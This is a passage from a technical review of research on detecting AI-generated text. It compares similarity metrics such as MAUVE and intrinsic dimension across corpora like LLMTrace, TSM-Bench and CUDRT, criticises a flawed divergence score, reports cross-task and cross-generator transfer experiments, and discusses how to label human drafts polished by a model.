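Creation has the highest overlap, which is odd because the model often sees only a title or some other detail of the source. The likely reason is that LLMTrace counts continuation as a form of creation. If the continued texts keep the human opening, they share many words with the source, while texts written from a title share few. The wide variation in the English creation scores fits this explanation, with a METEOR average of 0.396 and a standard deviation of 0.30. The Russian average is only 0.162.

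Overlap with a human text does not determine how hard a machine text is to detect. The faulty CUDRT samples that repeated a human text with "123" at the end would score almost 1 on METEOR, but a detector could catch all of them by looking for "123". A text with low overlap can still be hard to detect, since even two human journalists who cover the same council meeting may share few phrases.

### Generic and task-specific texts

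Quaremba and colleagues' main argument in TSM-Bench is that machine texts from real editing tasks are harder to detect than those from a generic prompt, and they support it by measuring similarity to human writing. They plotted edit distance, cosine similarity, shared single words and perplexity for Wikipedia articles generated from a generic prompt and for paragraphs, summaries and neutralised sentences from the editing tasks. The texts from the editing tasks were closer to human writing in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese. The researchers expect these texts to be harder to detect because their total variation distance from human writing should be smaller.

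When the task is to neutralise sentences, a model can get a high similarity score by changing very little. The model receives a biased sentence from Wikipedia and makes it neutral, and its output is compared with an editor's neutral version of the same sentence. With the best prompt, the English results had a ROUGE-L of 0.78, against 0.36 for summaries. But the editors had deleted only 14% of the words on average and added 7%. At those rates, 100 words of biased text become 93 words, 86 of them from the original, so a program that returned the biased sentence unchanged would have a ROUGE-L of about 0.89.

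Detectors were also least accurate on these sentences, as expected from the high overlap, though any single sentence gives a detector little evidence.

### Perplexity

Perplexity needs no source text. If a language model gives the N tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N)

A text in which every token had a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20.

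*Towards Reliable Detection of LLM-Generated Texts* compares the perplexity of human and GPT-3.5-Turbo texts for each operation in CUDRT. The machine texts generally had lower perplexity and a narrower range of scores. Given this pattern, a text with high perplexity is probably human, but one with low perplexity could be either, which is why detectors sometimes flag plainly worded human essays.

Translation was the exception. This fits the earlier finding from HC3 Plus that ChatGPT's translations resembled human ones much more than its summaries did.

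The comparison covers a single generator from 2023 and uses a small GPT-2 model to calculate the perplexity of the Chinese texts. A different scoring model would give different values, and text from newer generators may overlap more with human writing. The plots are still more useful than a single average because they show how much the human and machine ranges overlap.

### MAUVE and the direction of its scale

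In *MAUVE*, Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) proposed a measure that compares two whole sets of texts. A program turns each text into an embedding and groups the embeddings into clusters. It then records what share of the human texts (P) and what share of the machine texts (Q) fall in each cluster.

To compare P and Q, MAUVE uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) ÷ Q(x))

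which is 0 when the two are identical and grows when Q gives a low probability to something common under P. MAUVE blends P and Q into mixtures R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, with λ running from 0 to 1. For each mixture, it plots exp(−D(P‖R)) against exp(−D(Q‖R)), and the score is the area under the curve. If P and Q are identical, every mixture is identical to them too, both divergences are 0 and the area is 1. With the scaling that the standard software applies, two sets with no clusters in common score close to 0.

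A higher MAUVE score means that the machine and human texts are closer. Tolstykh and colleagues describe a lower score as closer to human text, but their own English results fit the original definition better. Creation had the highest MAUVE, at 0.331, and the highest scores for shared words, shared letter sequences and similarity of meaning. Restyling scored 0.139 on MAUVE, expansion 0.067 and summarising 0.065. Of the 15 English generators, Magistral Small had the highest scores on all four measures.

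The performance of their trained detectors points the same way. Averaging the MAUVE scores of the five generators that were easiest to detect and the five that were hardest gives:

| Language | Five easiest generators | Five hardest generators |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Russian | 0.10 | 0.25 |

If a lower score meant closer to human, the texts closest to human writing would be the easiest to catch.

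The Russian results are less consistent. Restyling had the highest MAUVE, but expansion was closest on shared words and meaning, and the detector missed summaries most often even though they had the lowest MAUVE. One generator, a T5 model, had a MAUVE of 0.997, which would make its output almost identical to human text. This may be due to a small sample, since MAUVE is unreliable on small samples. Tolstykh and colleagues aimed for 1,000 pairs per model but had 26,162 Russian pairs for about 30 models, so some models had fewer.

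Read correctly, the overall English score of 0.17 suggests a sizeable gap between the human and machine texts. Part of that gap may be due to length, since the comparison for summaries matches short machine texts with their longer sources. The score also depends on the embedding model and the number of clusters, so it can't safely be compared with MAUVE scores from other studies.

### Intrinsic dimension and a faulty divergence score

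Tolstykh and colleagues also compared the intrinsic dimension of the texts. A model turns each token into an embedding, which is a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The points of a text form a shape with far fewer dimensions, much as a crumpled thread is one-dimensional even when it fills a box. Intrinsic dimension is an estimate of how many dimensions that shape has, and for English texts it is usually about 9 or 10.

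Early work found that human texts had a higher intrinsic dimension than machine texts, but this does not hold for every corpus. In HC3, a collection of answers by people and ChatGPT, the average dimension was 8.76 for human texts and 7.38 for machine ones. In OutFox, a collection of school essays, it was 8.96 for human texts and 11.48 for machine ones.

Those figures come from Gritsai, Voznyuk and colleagues (2024), in *Are AI Detectors Good Enough?*, who examined 18 datasets from contests and research papers because they suspected that near-perfect detection scores came from poor data. To compare the dimensions of human texts (h) and machine texts (m), they proposed

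score = |D(h‖m) − D(m‖h)|

and treated a low score as a sign that the two are almost indistinguishable. Tolstykh and colleagues adopted it for LLMTrace.

KL divergence usually changes when the two distributions are swapped, and the score is only the size of that change, not a measure of how far apart the two groups are. For two normal distributions with the same variance σ², both directions equal (μ₁ − μ₂)² ÷ 2σ². With means of 0 and 3 and a variance of 1, each direction is 4.5, so the score is 0, even though a threshold halfway between the means would classify 93% of texts correctly. Adding the two directions would give 9, and the sum is 0 only when the distributions are the same.

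LLMTrace's own results suggest that the score responds more to differences in spread than to differences in the average. These are the figures for the part of the corpus with span labels, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Comparison | Human texts | Other texts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, human and mixed | 9.27 (1.87) | 9.26 (1.83) | 0.0017 |
| English, human and machine | 9.27 (1.87) | 9.83 (1.65) | 0.0233 |
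| Russian, human and mixed | 7.12 (0.87) | 7.15 (0.63) | 0.0332 |
| Russian, human and machine | 7.12 (0.87) | 7.27 (0.58) | 0.0483 |

The Russian mixed texts have nearly the same average as the human ones, but they score worse than the English machine texts, whose average differs from the human one by 0.56. The Russian figures also come from an English-language model, which Tolstykh and colleagues kept to compare their results with earlier ones.

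The score also ranks some older datasets in the wrong order. OutFox scores 0.025 and GhostBuster, another English dataset, scores 0.053, so OutFox should be harder to classify. But if the dimensions are roughly normally distributed, a simple threshold would correctly classify about 86% of the OutFox texts and only 51% of those in GhostBuster, where the averages are 9.84 and 9.76. Gritsai and colleagues may have calculated the score from sliding windows and the averages from whole texts, which could explain a small mismatch, but it is hard to see how it would explain a reversal this large.

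The score also doesn't predict how well a trained detector will do. Gritsai and colleagues trained the same kind of detector on every dataset. Among the 15 datasets with texts long enough for a reliable score, the detectors averaged an F1 of 0.944 on the five with the lowest scores and 0.933 on the five with the highest. The lowest score of all was 0.001, for a multilingual dataset from the SemEval 2024 contest, and the detector reached an F1 of 0.994 on that dataset.

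Gritsai and colleagues also measured the effect of altering the texts. In one test, they replaced each token with a synonym with 70% probability and compared how far the embeddings of human and machine texts moved on average. A score of zero means that the two averages are equal. LLMTrace's English texts scored −0.003, while HC3 scored 0.264. The score compares only averages, so two groups could score zero and still have very different spreads.

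Their sentence-shuffling test also has a flaw. They reverse the order of some sentences, express each text's movement as a share of the total for its class, and calculate the KL divergence between the two lists of shares. Using shares removes any overall difference in movement between the classes. If shuffling moved every machine text twice as far as the human text in the same place on the list, the result would still be 0. Reordering the texts in one list could also change the result.

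### How a detector can separate texts that measure alike

Tolstykh and colleagues conclude from the low divergence score and the synonym test that their machine texts are "structurally indistinguishable" from human writing, but their trained English detector reached an F1 of 0.986 on machine texts from the same corpus.

Both results can be right if "indistinguishable" refers only to the measured features. In the main English set, the average intrinsic dimension is 9.19 for human texts and 9.91 for machine texts, with standard deviations of 1.87 and 1.64. A threshold on this feature alone would classify about 58% of texts correctly, so the two classes overlap heavily on it, regardless of the divergence score's flaws.

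A trained detector can combine many such features. With 100 independent features, each separating the classes as weakly as intrinsic dimension does, it would classify about 98% of texts correctly. Real features of a text are not independent, so a detector would need more than 100, but a language model with billions of parameters has plenty available.

The detector's accuracy also puts a lower limit on how different the two classes are. It averaged 98.5% across human and machine texts, an error of 1.5%. The lowest error any detector can achieve is ½ × (1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the human and machine texts, so TV must be at least about 0.97 out of 1. A high similarity score would not contradict this, because a measure that reduces each text to one number can hide a difference between the classes.

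A large gap between human and machine texts on a single measure is good evidence that a corpus is easy for detectors, but a small gap is weak evidence of difficulty. Similarity scores are also useful for comparing generators within a corpus, as the MAUVE results suggest, provided the texts are similar in length.

Gritsai and colleagues suggest reading similarity and detection scores together. If a dataset's human and machine texts look alike on their similarity measures but a detector separates them almost perfectly, they take this as a sign that the detector has found an obvious structural feature. In LLMTrace, the detector could equally have found a real difference in how models write, spread over many small choices of wording.

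A corpus builder can look for shortcuts by training crude classifiers, for example on length and punctuation alone. If one of these performs nearly as well as the full detector, the builder has found a shortcut and can remove it. Word frequencies are a slightly less crude test, and they were enough to separate human from machine articles almost perfectly even in Laubrock's closely matched newspaper texts.

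## Experiments that train on one kind of text and test on another

A detector can score well on unseen texts from its own corpus by using a shortcut that the corpus builders missed. A harder test is to train it on one kind of text and test it on text with a different prompt, subject or generator. A detector that stays accurate has probably learned something about machine writing in general, while one that doesn't may have learned little beyond patterns specific to its training corpus.

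### Detectors on Wikipedia editing tasks

TSM-Bench includes several experiments of this kind. For most combinations of task and language, Quaremba and colleagues drew 2,700 human texts that editors had written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Six generators wrote the opening paragraph of a section, continued a paragraph, summarised an article as its introduction, or neutralised a biased sentence. Each human text has a machine counterpart, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

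They first tried four existing detectors that had done best in an earlier contest. Binoculars is a zero-shot detector. It compares how surprising a text is to one language model with how surprising a second model's predictions are to the first. The other three are trained detectors. These are their accuracies on English texts by GPT-4o:

| Detector | Generic articles | Opening paragraphs | Continued paragraphs | Summaries | Neutralised sentences |
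|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 97% | 56% | 47% | 58% | 53% |
| Desklib | 93% | 73% | 67% | 72% | 55% |
| RADAR | 92% | 61% | 58% | 54% | 55% |
| e5-small | 98% | 68% | 68% | 70% | 56% |

None of these detectors got more than 73% of texts right on the editing tasks, although they did well enough on the generic articles to seem nearly ready for use.

Text length probably contributes to the drop, along with the prompt. The generic articles are full-length, while the editing tasks produce paragraphs or single sentences, which give a detector less evidence.

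Quaremba and colleagues then trained detectors on the tasks themselves. For every combination of task, language and generator, they trained two multilingual language models, XLM-RoBERTa and mDeBERTa, on 80% of the texts. They also gave each zero-shot detector the threshold with the highest value of

J = share of machine texts caught − share of human texts wrongly flagged

When the classes are the same size, accuracy equals (1 + J) ÷ 2, so the threshold with the highest J is also the most accurate one. The English accuracies, averaged over the six generators, were:

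| Detector | Opening paragraphs | Continued paragraphs | Summaries | Neutralised sentences | Neutralised paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars (zero-shot) | 57.8% | 52.1% | 60.4% | 51.9% | 57.1% |
| GECScore (zero-shot) | 75.6% | 56.1% | 75.8% | 64.2% | 73.8% |
| XLM-RoBERTa (trained) | 84.6% | 84.3% | 91.5% | 64.6% | 78.8% |
| mDeBERTa (trained) | 89.0% | 86.2% | 90.4% | 63.4% | 80.6% |

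Binoculars did little better than guessing even with a threshold chosen for each setting, so a badly placed threshold can't explain its failure. GECScore, which asks GPT-3.5 to correct a text's grammar on the assumption that people make more mistakes than models, did better. It did worst on continued paragraphs, perhaps because half of each machine text there is human-written and contains human mistakes.

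Training helped a great deal, but the trained detectors still misjudged about one in eight opening paragraphs. They averaged 64.0% on neutralised English sentences, against 79.7% on whole neutralised paragraphs. Both were neutralised in the same way, so the sentences' short length probably explains much of their difficulty.

### Training on task texts and testing on generic ones

Quaremba and colleagues next tested whether detectors trained on one of these kinds of text also worked on the other. They trained mDeBERTa on a mixture of opening paragraphs and summaries, and other copies of it on generic Wikipedia articles, news or customer reviews. GPT-4o wrote all the machine texts. The researchers cut every text to at most 160 tokens, roughly 120 English words, so that whole articles had no advantage in length.

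These are the results for the detectors trained on Wikipedia texts:

| Training texts | Tested on task texts | On generic Wikipedia | On news | On reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, tasks | 90.7% | 92.8% | 88.8% | 87.5% |
| English, generic | 50.2% | 100.0% | 79.7% | 61.0% |
| Portuguese, tasks | 82.6% | 92.3% | 75.8% | 98.8% |
| Portuguese, generic | 50.8% | 99.6% | 99.3% | 96.6% |
| Vietnamese, tasks | 82.8% | 80.0% | 61.8% | 96.0% |
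| Vietnamese, generic | 75.8% | 92.8% | 65.4% | 94.7% |

In English, the detector trained on editing tasks performed about equally well on every kind of text. The detector trained on generic articles was perfect on other generic articles but no better than guessing on the editing tasks.

The other languages support the idea less clearly. The Portuguese detector trained on generic articles also failed on task texts, but it did much better on news than the task-trained one. In Vietnamese, the generic detector scored only seven points below the task-trained one on task texts and beat it on news. Each figure comes from a few hundred test texts, so a difference of two or three points means little.

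Quaremba and colleagues used SHAP, a method that divides a detector's score among the tokens of a text, to find out what the English detectors had learned. The detector trained on generic articles depended heavily on two formatting marks, "==" and "#". Wikipedia editors put "==" around section headings in an article's source, while chatbots usually mark headings with "#". If these marks were left in the human and machine articles, the detector could tell the classes apart from the marks alone.

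That would also explain the 50.2%. The task prompts ask for a single paragraph or summary, which has no headings, so the detector had lost its main clue. The result therefore partly reflects how the texts were cleaned. Stripping the marks from both classes, as Tolstykh and colleagues do with Markdown, might have produced a generic detector that transferred better.

Clean formatting would probably not have closed the whole gap. English detectors trained on generic news and reviews, where headings are presumably rare, reached only 68.2% and 73.3% on the task texts. But their training texts also differed from the task texts in subject, so the low scores could be due to the prompt, the genre or both.

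Accuracy also doesn't show whether a new threshold would fix a detector that does poorly on new texts. The detector may still score most machine texts higher than human ones, but with all the scores shifted to one side of the threshold. A new threshold would help in that case, but not if the detector can no longer rank the texts. An AUROC for each pair of training and test sets would distinguish the two cases.

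### Transfer between operations

For the last experiment on TSM-Bench, Quaremba and colleagues trained mDeBERTa on one editing task and tested it on the others. These are the English accuracies, again on texts by GPT-4o:

| Trained on | Opening paragraphs | Continued paragraphs | Summaries | Neutralised sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening paragraphs | 91.3% | 62.6% | 61.9% | 56.9% |
| Continued paragraphs | 50.2% | 92.0% | 50.0% | 49.8% |
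| Summaries | 82.9% | 73.6% | 90.2% | 59.9% |
| Neutralised sentences | 51.1% | 50.4% | 45.3% | 58.9% |

The detector trained on continued paragraphs did best of all on its own task but no better than chance on the rest. Every machine text it trained on had a human first half, so it may have learned to detect a change of voice partway through, which a paragraph written entirely by a model doesn't have. If so, adding continued texts to a corpus and labelling them simply as machine-written may teach a detector something that doesn't help on other texts.

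Detectors trained on summaries did best, averaging 72.1% on the other three tasks. Similar results for Portuguese, Vietnamese and a second generator, Qwen 2.5, led the team to recommend training on several tasks at once. They did not test a detector trained on all four.

In Portuguese, the detector trained on neutralised sentences scored 63.0% on such sentences but 75.1% on opening paragraphs and 78.8% on summaries. This is unusual, because a detector would normally do worse on an unfamiliar task. The detector may have learned a weak signal from single sentences that became more useful when a text contained several of them.

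### Why CUDRT gave a different answer

*Towards Reliable Detection of LLM-Generated Texts* (2024) reports that detectors trained on CUDRT's summarised and condensed English texts scored above 0.98 out of 1 on its updated, deleted and rewritten texts. In Chinese, detectors trained on created or translated texts transferred poorly to other operations.

Text length may explain much of the difference. CUDRT's source texts are mostly 1,000 to 2,000 words long, so a polished or rewritten version is usually many times the length of a TSM-Bench paragraph. The trained detectors were right about 65% of the time on neutralised sentences. If a detector had that accuracy on every sentence and the sentences gave independent evidence, a majority vote would be right 83% of the time over nine sentences and more than 99% of the time over 75 sentences, or about 1,500 words. Sentences in a real article are not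 independent, so the gain would be smaller, but a weak clue that carries over to a new operation can still be enough to classify a long text.

Shared source texts could also have raised the scores, because CUDRT reuses its core articles across operations. *Towards Reliable Detection of LLM-Generated Texts* describes a 4:1 ratio of training to test texts but no rule that keeps all texts made from one article in the same split. If the builders split each operation separately at random, about 80% of the source articles in the polished test set would also be in the condensed training set.

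A detector that had memorised those human articles could label them correctly and treat any unfamiliar version as machine-written, though this has not been established.

In TSM-Bench, by contrast, the neutralised sentences come from a different collection from the paragraphs and summaries. Neutralising a sentence and summarising an article also have much less in common than condensing and polishing an article. Condensing and polishing both keep most of the article's sentences, so a detector trained on one is tested on similar text when it is applied to the other.

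In both CUDRT and TSM-Bench, summaries were good training material. Detectors trained on newly created text struggled with other operations, at least in CUDRT's Chinese texts and TSM-Bench's English ones. The studies differ mainly in how much accuracy detectors kept, and TSM-Bench is the better guide for checking short texts.

### Which operation is hardest to detect

A detector trained on all the operations at once may find them unequally difficult. Tolstykh and colleagues trained separate English and Russian detectors on everything in LLMTrace. The share of machine texts that each caught was:

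| Operation | English | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Create | 0.937 | 0.984 |
| Summarise or simplify | 0.988 | 0.965 |
| Expand | 0.997 | 0.987 |
| Restyle | 0.993 | 0.988 |

The English detector missed 6.3% of created texts and 0.3% of expanded ones. The Russian detector missed summaries most often. These figures cover only machine texts, so they don't show whether the detectors were more likely to wrongly flag the human texts paired with some operations.

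Creation may be the hardest operation in English because it includes continued texts, some of which seem to keep a human opening. Expansion is probably easy because the model adds a lot of its own prose, as in the invented essay about the library.

*Towards Reliable Detection of LLM-Generated Texts* reports that detectors trained only on question answering gave nearly the opposite ranking on CUDRT, with created texts the easiest to detect. Answering a question creates a new text, so these detectors had trained on something close to the create category and had no examples of condensing or polishing. How hard an operation is to detect therefore depends on the training data as well as on the operation, and a benchmark's difficulty ranking may reflect its detectors' training more than the texts.

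### Varying the wording of the prompt

Two prompts can ask for the same operation in different ways. To measure the effect, Xia and colleagues generated counterparts to 12,000 human abstracts, news articles, reviews and answers with seven models and six kinds of prompt:

- a plain request with details such as the title and length
- the same kind of request with three human texts from the same collection as examples
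- a request to imitate the style of a given human text
- a request that tells the model to think step by step
- a request with written step-by-step instructions, based on an example human text
- a request followed by up to three rounds in which the model criticises its draft and revises it to sound more human

They trained 168 detectors of each of two designs, one for every combination of prompt, model and genre. When only the kind of prompt changed between training and testing, most detectors lost little accuracy. The exception was the prompt with three human examples: accuracy fell to between 80% and 89% when detectors trained on its texts and were tested on texts from other prompts, or the reverse.

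Once Xia and colleagues had cleaned the machine texts, rewording the request did limited damage, in contrast to TSM-Bench's English failure. But all six prompts were for a new text on a given subject. The model never had to continue, summarise or correct a human text, so the experiment can't show that changing the operation would do as little damage.

Genre mattered more than the wording of the prompt. Detectors trained on scientific abstracts were as low as 57% accurate on news articles, even though the prompt and the generator were the same. Detectors trained on reviews or answers did better on news. Someone building a corpus on a fixed budget would probably gain more from adding genres than from rewording the prompts.

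Xia and colleagues also looked for the reasons. They calculated how far 80 features of language, such as verb tense and pronoun use, separated human from machine texts in each training set. They then subtracted the same figure for the test set and correlated the difference with accuracy.

The clearest overall correlation was with past-tense verbs, at 0.416, for one detector design trained on text from one generator and tested on text from another. For detectors trained on one genre and tested on another, the researchers point to the passive voice, which is common in abstracts. Its correlation was only about 0.29, and no feature remained significant for genres after they corrected for testing so many features.

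Their method could also miss some real effects. Because it keeps the direction of each change, a feature that harms accuracy whether it rises or falls could show no correlation. Even a strong correlation would not prove that the feature caused the loss of accuracy.

Training on many prompts at once is a natural precaution with a small measured benefit. In 2024, Li and colleagues used 200 rewriting prompts, which raised RAIDAR's AUROC by less than three points.

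The same paper gives a stronger example of poor transfer. Li and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on the texts from their 200 prompts. It had the highest AUROC of all their detectors on similar texts, but the lowest on M4, an older collection with other generators, subjects and lengths. Their own detector, which had the same number of trainable parameters, beat it on M4 by 51 points of AUROC. Since AUROC cannot exceed 1, the classifier scored at most 0.49, which is worse than guessing.

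This complicates the finding that training on task texts prepares a detector for generic ones. The classifier's training texts were all rewrites, which should be close to human writing, and M4 is one of the collections that Quaremba and colleagues describe as largely generic. A detector trained on difficult texts can evidently still fail on easier ones if the generators and subjects change too.

Limiting how much a detector can learn seems to help it on texts unlike those it was trained on. When Li and colleagues reduced the number of trainable parameters in their own detector, it did worse on texts like those in its training set and better on M4.

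Another approach is to collect prompts that people really use. *C-ReD* (2026) introduces a Chinese corpus built from such prompts and reports that detectors trained on it transferred well to unseen generators and to other Chinese datasets. The realistic prompts may explain only part of this result, since the corpus also covers a wider range of models and subjects than earlier Chinese ones.

### When the generators change

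Companies release new models every few months, so the generators in a corpus are soon out of date. To imitate the arrival of an unknown model, Tolstykh and colleagues removed every model of one family from the training data and tested the detector on a member of that family. They did this for three families with the smaller of their two detector designs. Recall at 1% false positives was:

| Family left out | Model tested | Trained on all families | Trained without this family |
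|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.941 | 0.947 |
| Mistral | Ministral 8B | 0.859 | 0.846 |
| Llama | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.934 | 0.932 |

Leaving a model family out of the training data made almost no difference. The detector caught fewer texts by the Mistral model in either case, so some generators seem to be harder to detect whether or not a detector was trained on text from related models.

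The DeepSeek test was easier than it looks because the model is a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek's output, and the detector's training data still included text from other Qwen models. The held-out models' texts also came from the same prompts and source collections as the rest, and the models date from the same period. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how a detector handles an unfamiliar model of the same generation, but weaker evidence for a much newer one.

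Training on text from a single generator is riskier. Xia and colleagues found that detectors trained only on Qwen or Solar texts did poorly on Llama texts, while transfer between the other models was steadier. LLMTrace's detectors were trained on text from dozens of generators, which is probably why leaving out the Llama family reduced their performance so little.

Detectors can also struggle with text from models older than those in their training data. When Tolstykh and colleagues tested their span detectors on two earlier collections without further training, the detectors did better on text by GPT-3.5, which was in LLMTrace, than on text by GPT-2 and CTRL, which were not. Replacing all the old generators in a corpus with new ones may therefore leave a detector unable to detect text from the small, dated models that some people still run.

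Zero-shot detectors did poorly on LLMTrace, even though they have no training corpus to go out of date. Fast-DetectGPT classified 68.9% of the English texts and 64.3% of the Russian ones correctly. Binoculars was right on 60.3% in English and 41.2% in Russian, where it labelled almost everything human. Both used default thresholds set for English, which must explain some of the poor Russian results. But DetectGPT's AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was only 0.61 in English and 0.59 in Russian.

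A zero-shot detector can also fail on a new generator whose text a trained detector identifies easily. On the English opening paragraphs that DeepSeek wrote for TSM-Bench, Binoculars was right 52% of the time and mDeBERTa 98%, its best result on any of the six generators. DeepSeek's wording apparently lacked the kind of predictability that Binoculars measures, but it was distinctive enough for a detector trained on examples of it. The trained detector loses this advantage if its training corpus has no examples from that model or a similar one.

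The results for existing detectors in TSM-Bench are more encouraging. RADAR dates from 2023, a year before GPT-4o, yet it judged 92% of the generic articles correctly. Its accuracy fell to 61% on opening paragraphs by GPT-4o. In that comparison, the new task and the shorter texts lowered accuracy far more than the new generator did.

The NLPCC contest of 2026 tests both kinds of change at once. Its training texts come mainly from CUDRT's Chinese completions, which date from 2024. The organisers build the test set on a different benchmark, DetectRL, with several generators and subjects. A detector that does well in the contest works on unfamiliar texts, but a poor result can't be traced to the models, the prompts or the faulty training samples in particular.

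None of the generators in these training and transfer experiments came out in 2026, except possibly some in the contest's test set. To measure how fast a corpus ages, researchers would need to keep the detector fixed and give each new model the same prompts and source texts, so that only the generator differed between tests. This would take modest effort for a corpus such as LLMTrace, whose builders already have the human texts and prompts and would need only to generate new replies.

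## Tests and labels for human texts that a model has rewritten

The content and wording of a text can have different authors, as when a model rewrites a person's draft. Most test sets contain only human texts and texts that a model wrote from scratch, so a detector can do well on them by responding to either the content or the wording. Perrone and Romano built ARB to test detectors on texts whose content and wording come from different sources.

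### Four versions of each text

They took 1,800 human texts of 150 to 500 words, divided equally between news articles, stories and web pages. Four models each produced three more texts from every one:

- a new text on the same topic, for which the model saw only a summary, a story prompt or at most 40 words of the original
- a rewrite of the human text, which had to keep the meaning and the important facts, change the wording where possible and stay about as long
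- a rewrite of the model's own new text, with nearly the same instructions

Perrone and Romano then ran five existing detectors on all the texts. Two of them, older designs trained for a 2023 study, never caught more than 2.5% of any kind of machine text. The recall of the other three at 1% false positives was:

| Detector | New model text | Rewritten human text | Rewritten model text |
|---|---|---|---|
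| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2% | 30.8% | 78.3% |
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 15.1% | 83.0% |
| RADAR | 66.8% | 12.2% | 64.6% |

A second pass through the same model lowered recall by 2 to 13 points. Recall on rewritten human text was 55 to 78 points lower than on new model text. Fast-DetectGPT still gave a rewritten human text a higher score than an untouched one 87% of the time, but the difference was too small to push the scores past such a strict threshold.

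Perrone and Romano conclude that who wrote the draft and how heavily the model rewrote it both plausibly contribute to the gap, because the models changed the human texts more than their own (an edit distance, counted in words, of 0.60 against 0.35). They make no causal claim about either factor.

The edit distances also suggest that many human words survived. If Perrone and Romano divided the distance by the length of the longer text, as is usual, about 40% of the person's words stayed in place. The rewrites were on average 80% as long as the originals, so surviving words would make up about half of each rewritten human text. Many of these are probably words like "the" and "of". In a rewritten model text, every word is the model's, including those the second pass left unchanged. ARB therefore doesn't fully separate content from wording, and the remaining human words may partly explain the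 low recall.

Perrone and Romano suggest a future test in which the models change both kinds of draft equally. That would help, but the unchanged words would still be human in one case and the model's in the other. Another approach is to edit the same human drafts to different degrees. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) does this with 936 drafts, each in three edited versions, and measures how well a new zero-shot detector separates them from 936 texts that models wrote directly:

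| Share of the human draft changed | AUROC against direct model text | Recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.935 | 79% |
| 20–40% | 0.881 | 69% |
| 40–60% | 0.823 | 58% |
| 60–80% | 0.777 | 52% |

The more a model changed a draft, the more the result looked like text generated directly by a model. Even the most heavily edited drafts could still be told apart from such text to some extent, so this detector's scores depended on more than whether a model had been involved.

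ARB's four generators are small open models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, so the high recall on their direct output may not carry over to stronger models. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) ran the same two zero-shot detectors on prose passages that five leading commercial models had written for mathematical papers. Binoculars caught 0.1% of the passages and Fast-DetectGPT caught 0.6%. The test used a stricter limit of 0.1% false positives and an unusual genre, but it suggests that zero-shot detectors also have serious problems with text that models write directly.

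### When low recall is a failure

Fast-DetectGPT flags 30.8% of human texts that a model has rewritten, and Binoculars flags 15%. If these texts should count as machine-written, Fast-DetectGPT misses 69% of them and Binoculars misses 85%. If they should count as human, the percentages flagged are false positive rates. Fast-DetectGPT therefore looks better when the texts are labelled as machine-written and Binoculars when they are labelled as human, but neither does well under either label.

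An invented peer review shows why people disagree about the label. A reviewer writes:

> The experiment is nice but I don't believe the second claim. They only tested 12 people, all from the same course, and the effect goes away if you leave out two of them. Please run it again with more people or claim less.

The reviewer asks a model to go through the paragraph sentence by sentence and make it more fluent without changing the meaning:

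> The experiment is well designed, but the second claim is not convincing. The authors tested only 12 people, all from the same course, and the effect disappears when two of them are excluded. Please repeat the experiment with more participants or make a more modest claim.

Twenty-six of the 46 words in the new version come from the reviewer, in their original order. Every criticism also comes from the reviewer, who must have read the paper closely enough to notice the effect of two participants.

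The argument for the machine label is that the model chose much of the wording, and wording is most of what a detector can use. The label also suits a teacher who is marking a student's command of English, because the model's polishing hides the student's own English. Zhang and colleagues chose the machine label for two-class detectors in MixSet, their 2024 corpus of mixed texts, because people often want to know whether a model had any part in a text. One of their examples is a student who alters a few words of a model's essay to avoid detection.

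The case against labelling these texts as machine-written is that the ideas are the person's. *Why "100% AI-Generated" Is a Verdict, Not a Fact*, an opinion post on a Springer Nature site, argues that polishing a research paper's grammar does not change the standing of the scholar's hypotheses or experimental design. Many rules also allow people to polish their writing with a model. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* describes policies that bar reviewers from using language models except to polish, paraphrase or correct reviews they wrote themselves. All five detectors in that study, two of them commercial, labelled some polished reviews as AI-generated. A detector trained on polished texts labelled as machine-written would make this worse, since it would flag reviewers for doing what the policy permits.

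How to label a human text that a model has rewritten depends on the detector's use, because a language teacher and a conference organiser need different things from a detector. Corpus builders often don't say which use they have in mind. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) observes that existing datasets use their own criteria for AI-generated text, which are sometimes implicit and only loosely connected to real needs. Builders can make the criteria explicit by requiring a minimum share of machine-written words before a document counts as AI-generated, or by adding classes beyond human and AI.

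### A third class for polished text

MixSet was an early attempt to compare two classes with three. Zhang and colleagues trained the same detectors both ways on its texts, which GPT-4, Llama 2 and human editors had revised. The average F1 on mixed texts was:

| Detector | Two classes, mixed text counts as machine | Three classes |
|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 0.876 | 0.775 |
| ChatGPT Detector | 0.660 | 0.304 |
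| DistilBERT | 0.664 | 0.261 |

The two-class figures make detection look better than it was. DistilBERT scored exactly 0.667 on 11 of the 12 kinds of mixed text, which is the score a program would get by labelling every text machine-written if half the test texts were human. It could still tell ordinary human and machine texts apart, scoring 0.984 on them, but it seems to have been unable to distinguish mixed texts from the human ones in the same test.

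RADAR, by far the largest of the three detectors, was the only one that handled a third class adequately, but its F1 was only 0.43 and 0.51 on machine texts that people had edited. These results date from 2024, and the training data included about 3,000 mixed texts, which is few for a class with so many forms.

Huang and colleagues had far more data. They took passages from mathematical papers that predate ChatGPT and had a model rewrite each one to improve its fluency and clarity while keeping the meaning. Their text-based detector trained on 71,031 of these polished passages, along with about 114,000 human passages and as many AI-generated ones. SnapJudge, which reads an image of the page instead of the extracted text, trained on 70,236 polished passages.

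Both detectors decide in two steps. The model gives each passage a score for every class: z₀ for human, z₁ for AI-generated and z₂ for polished. The program first calculates

s = ln(e^z₁ + e^z₂) − z₀

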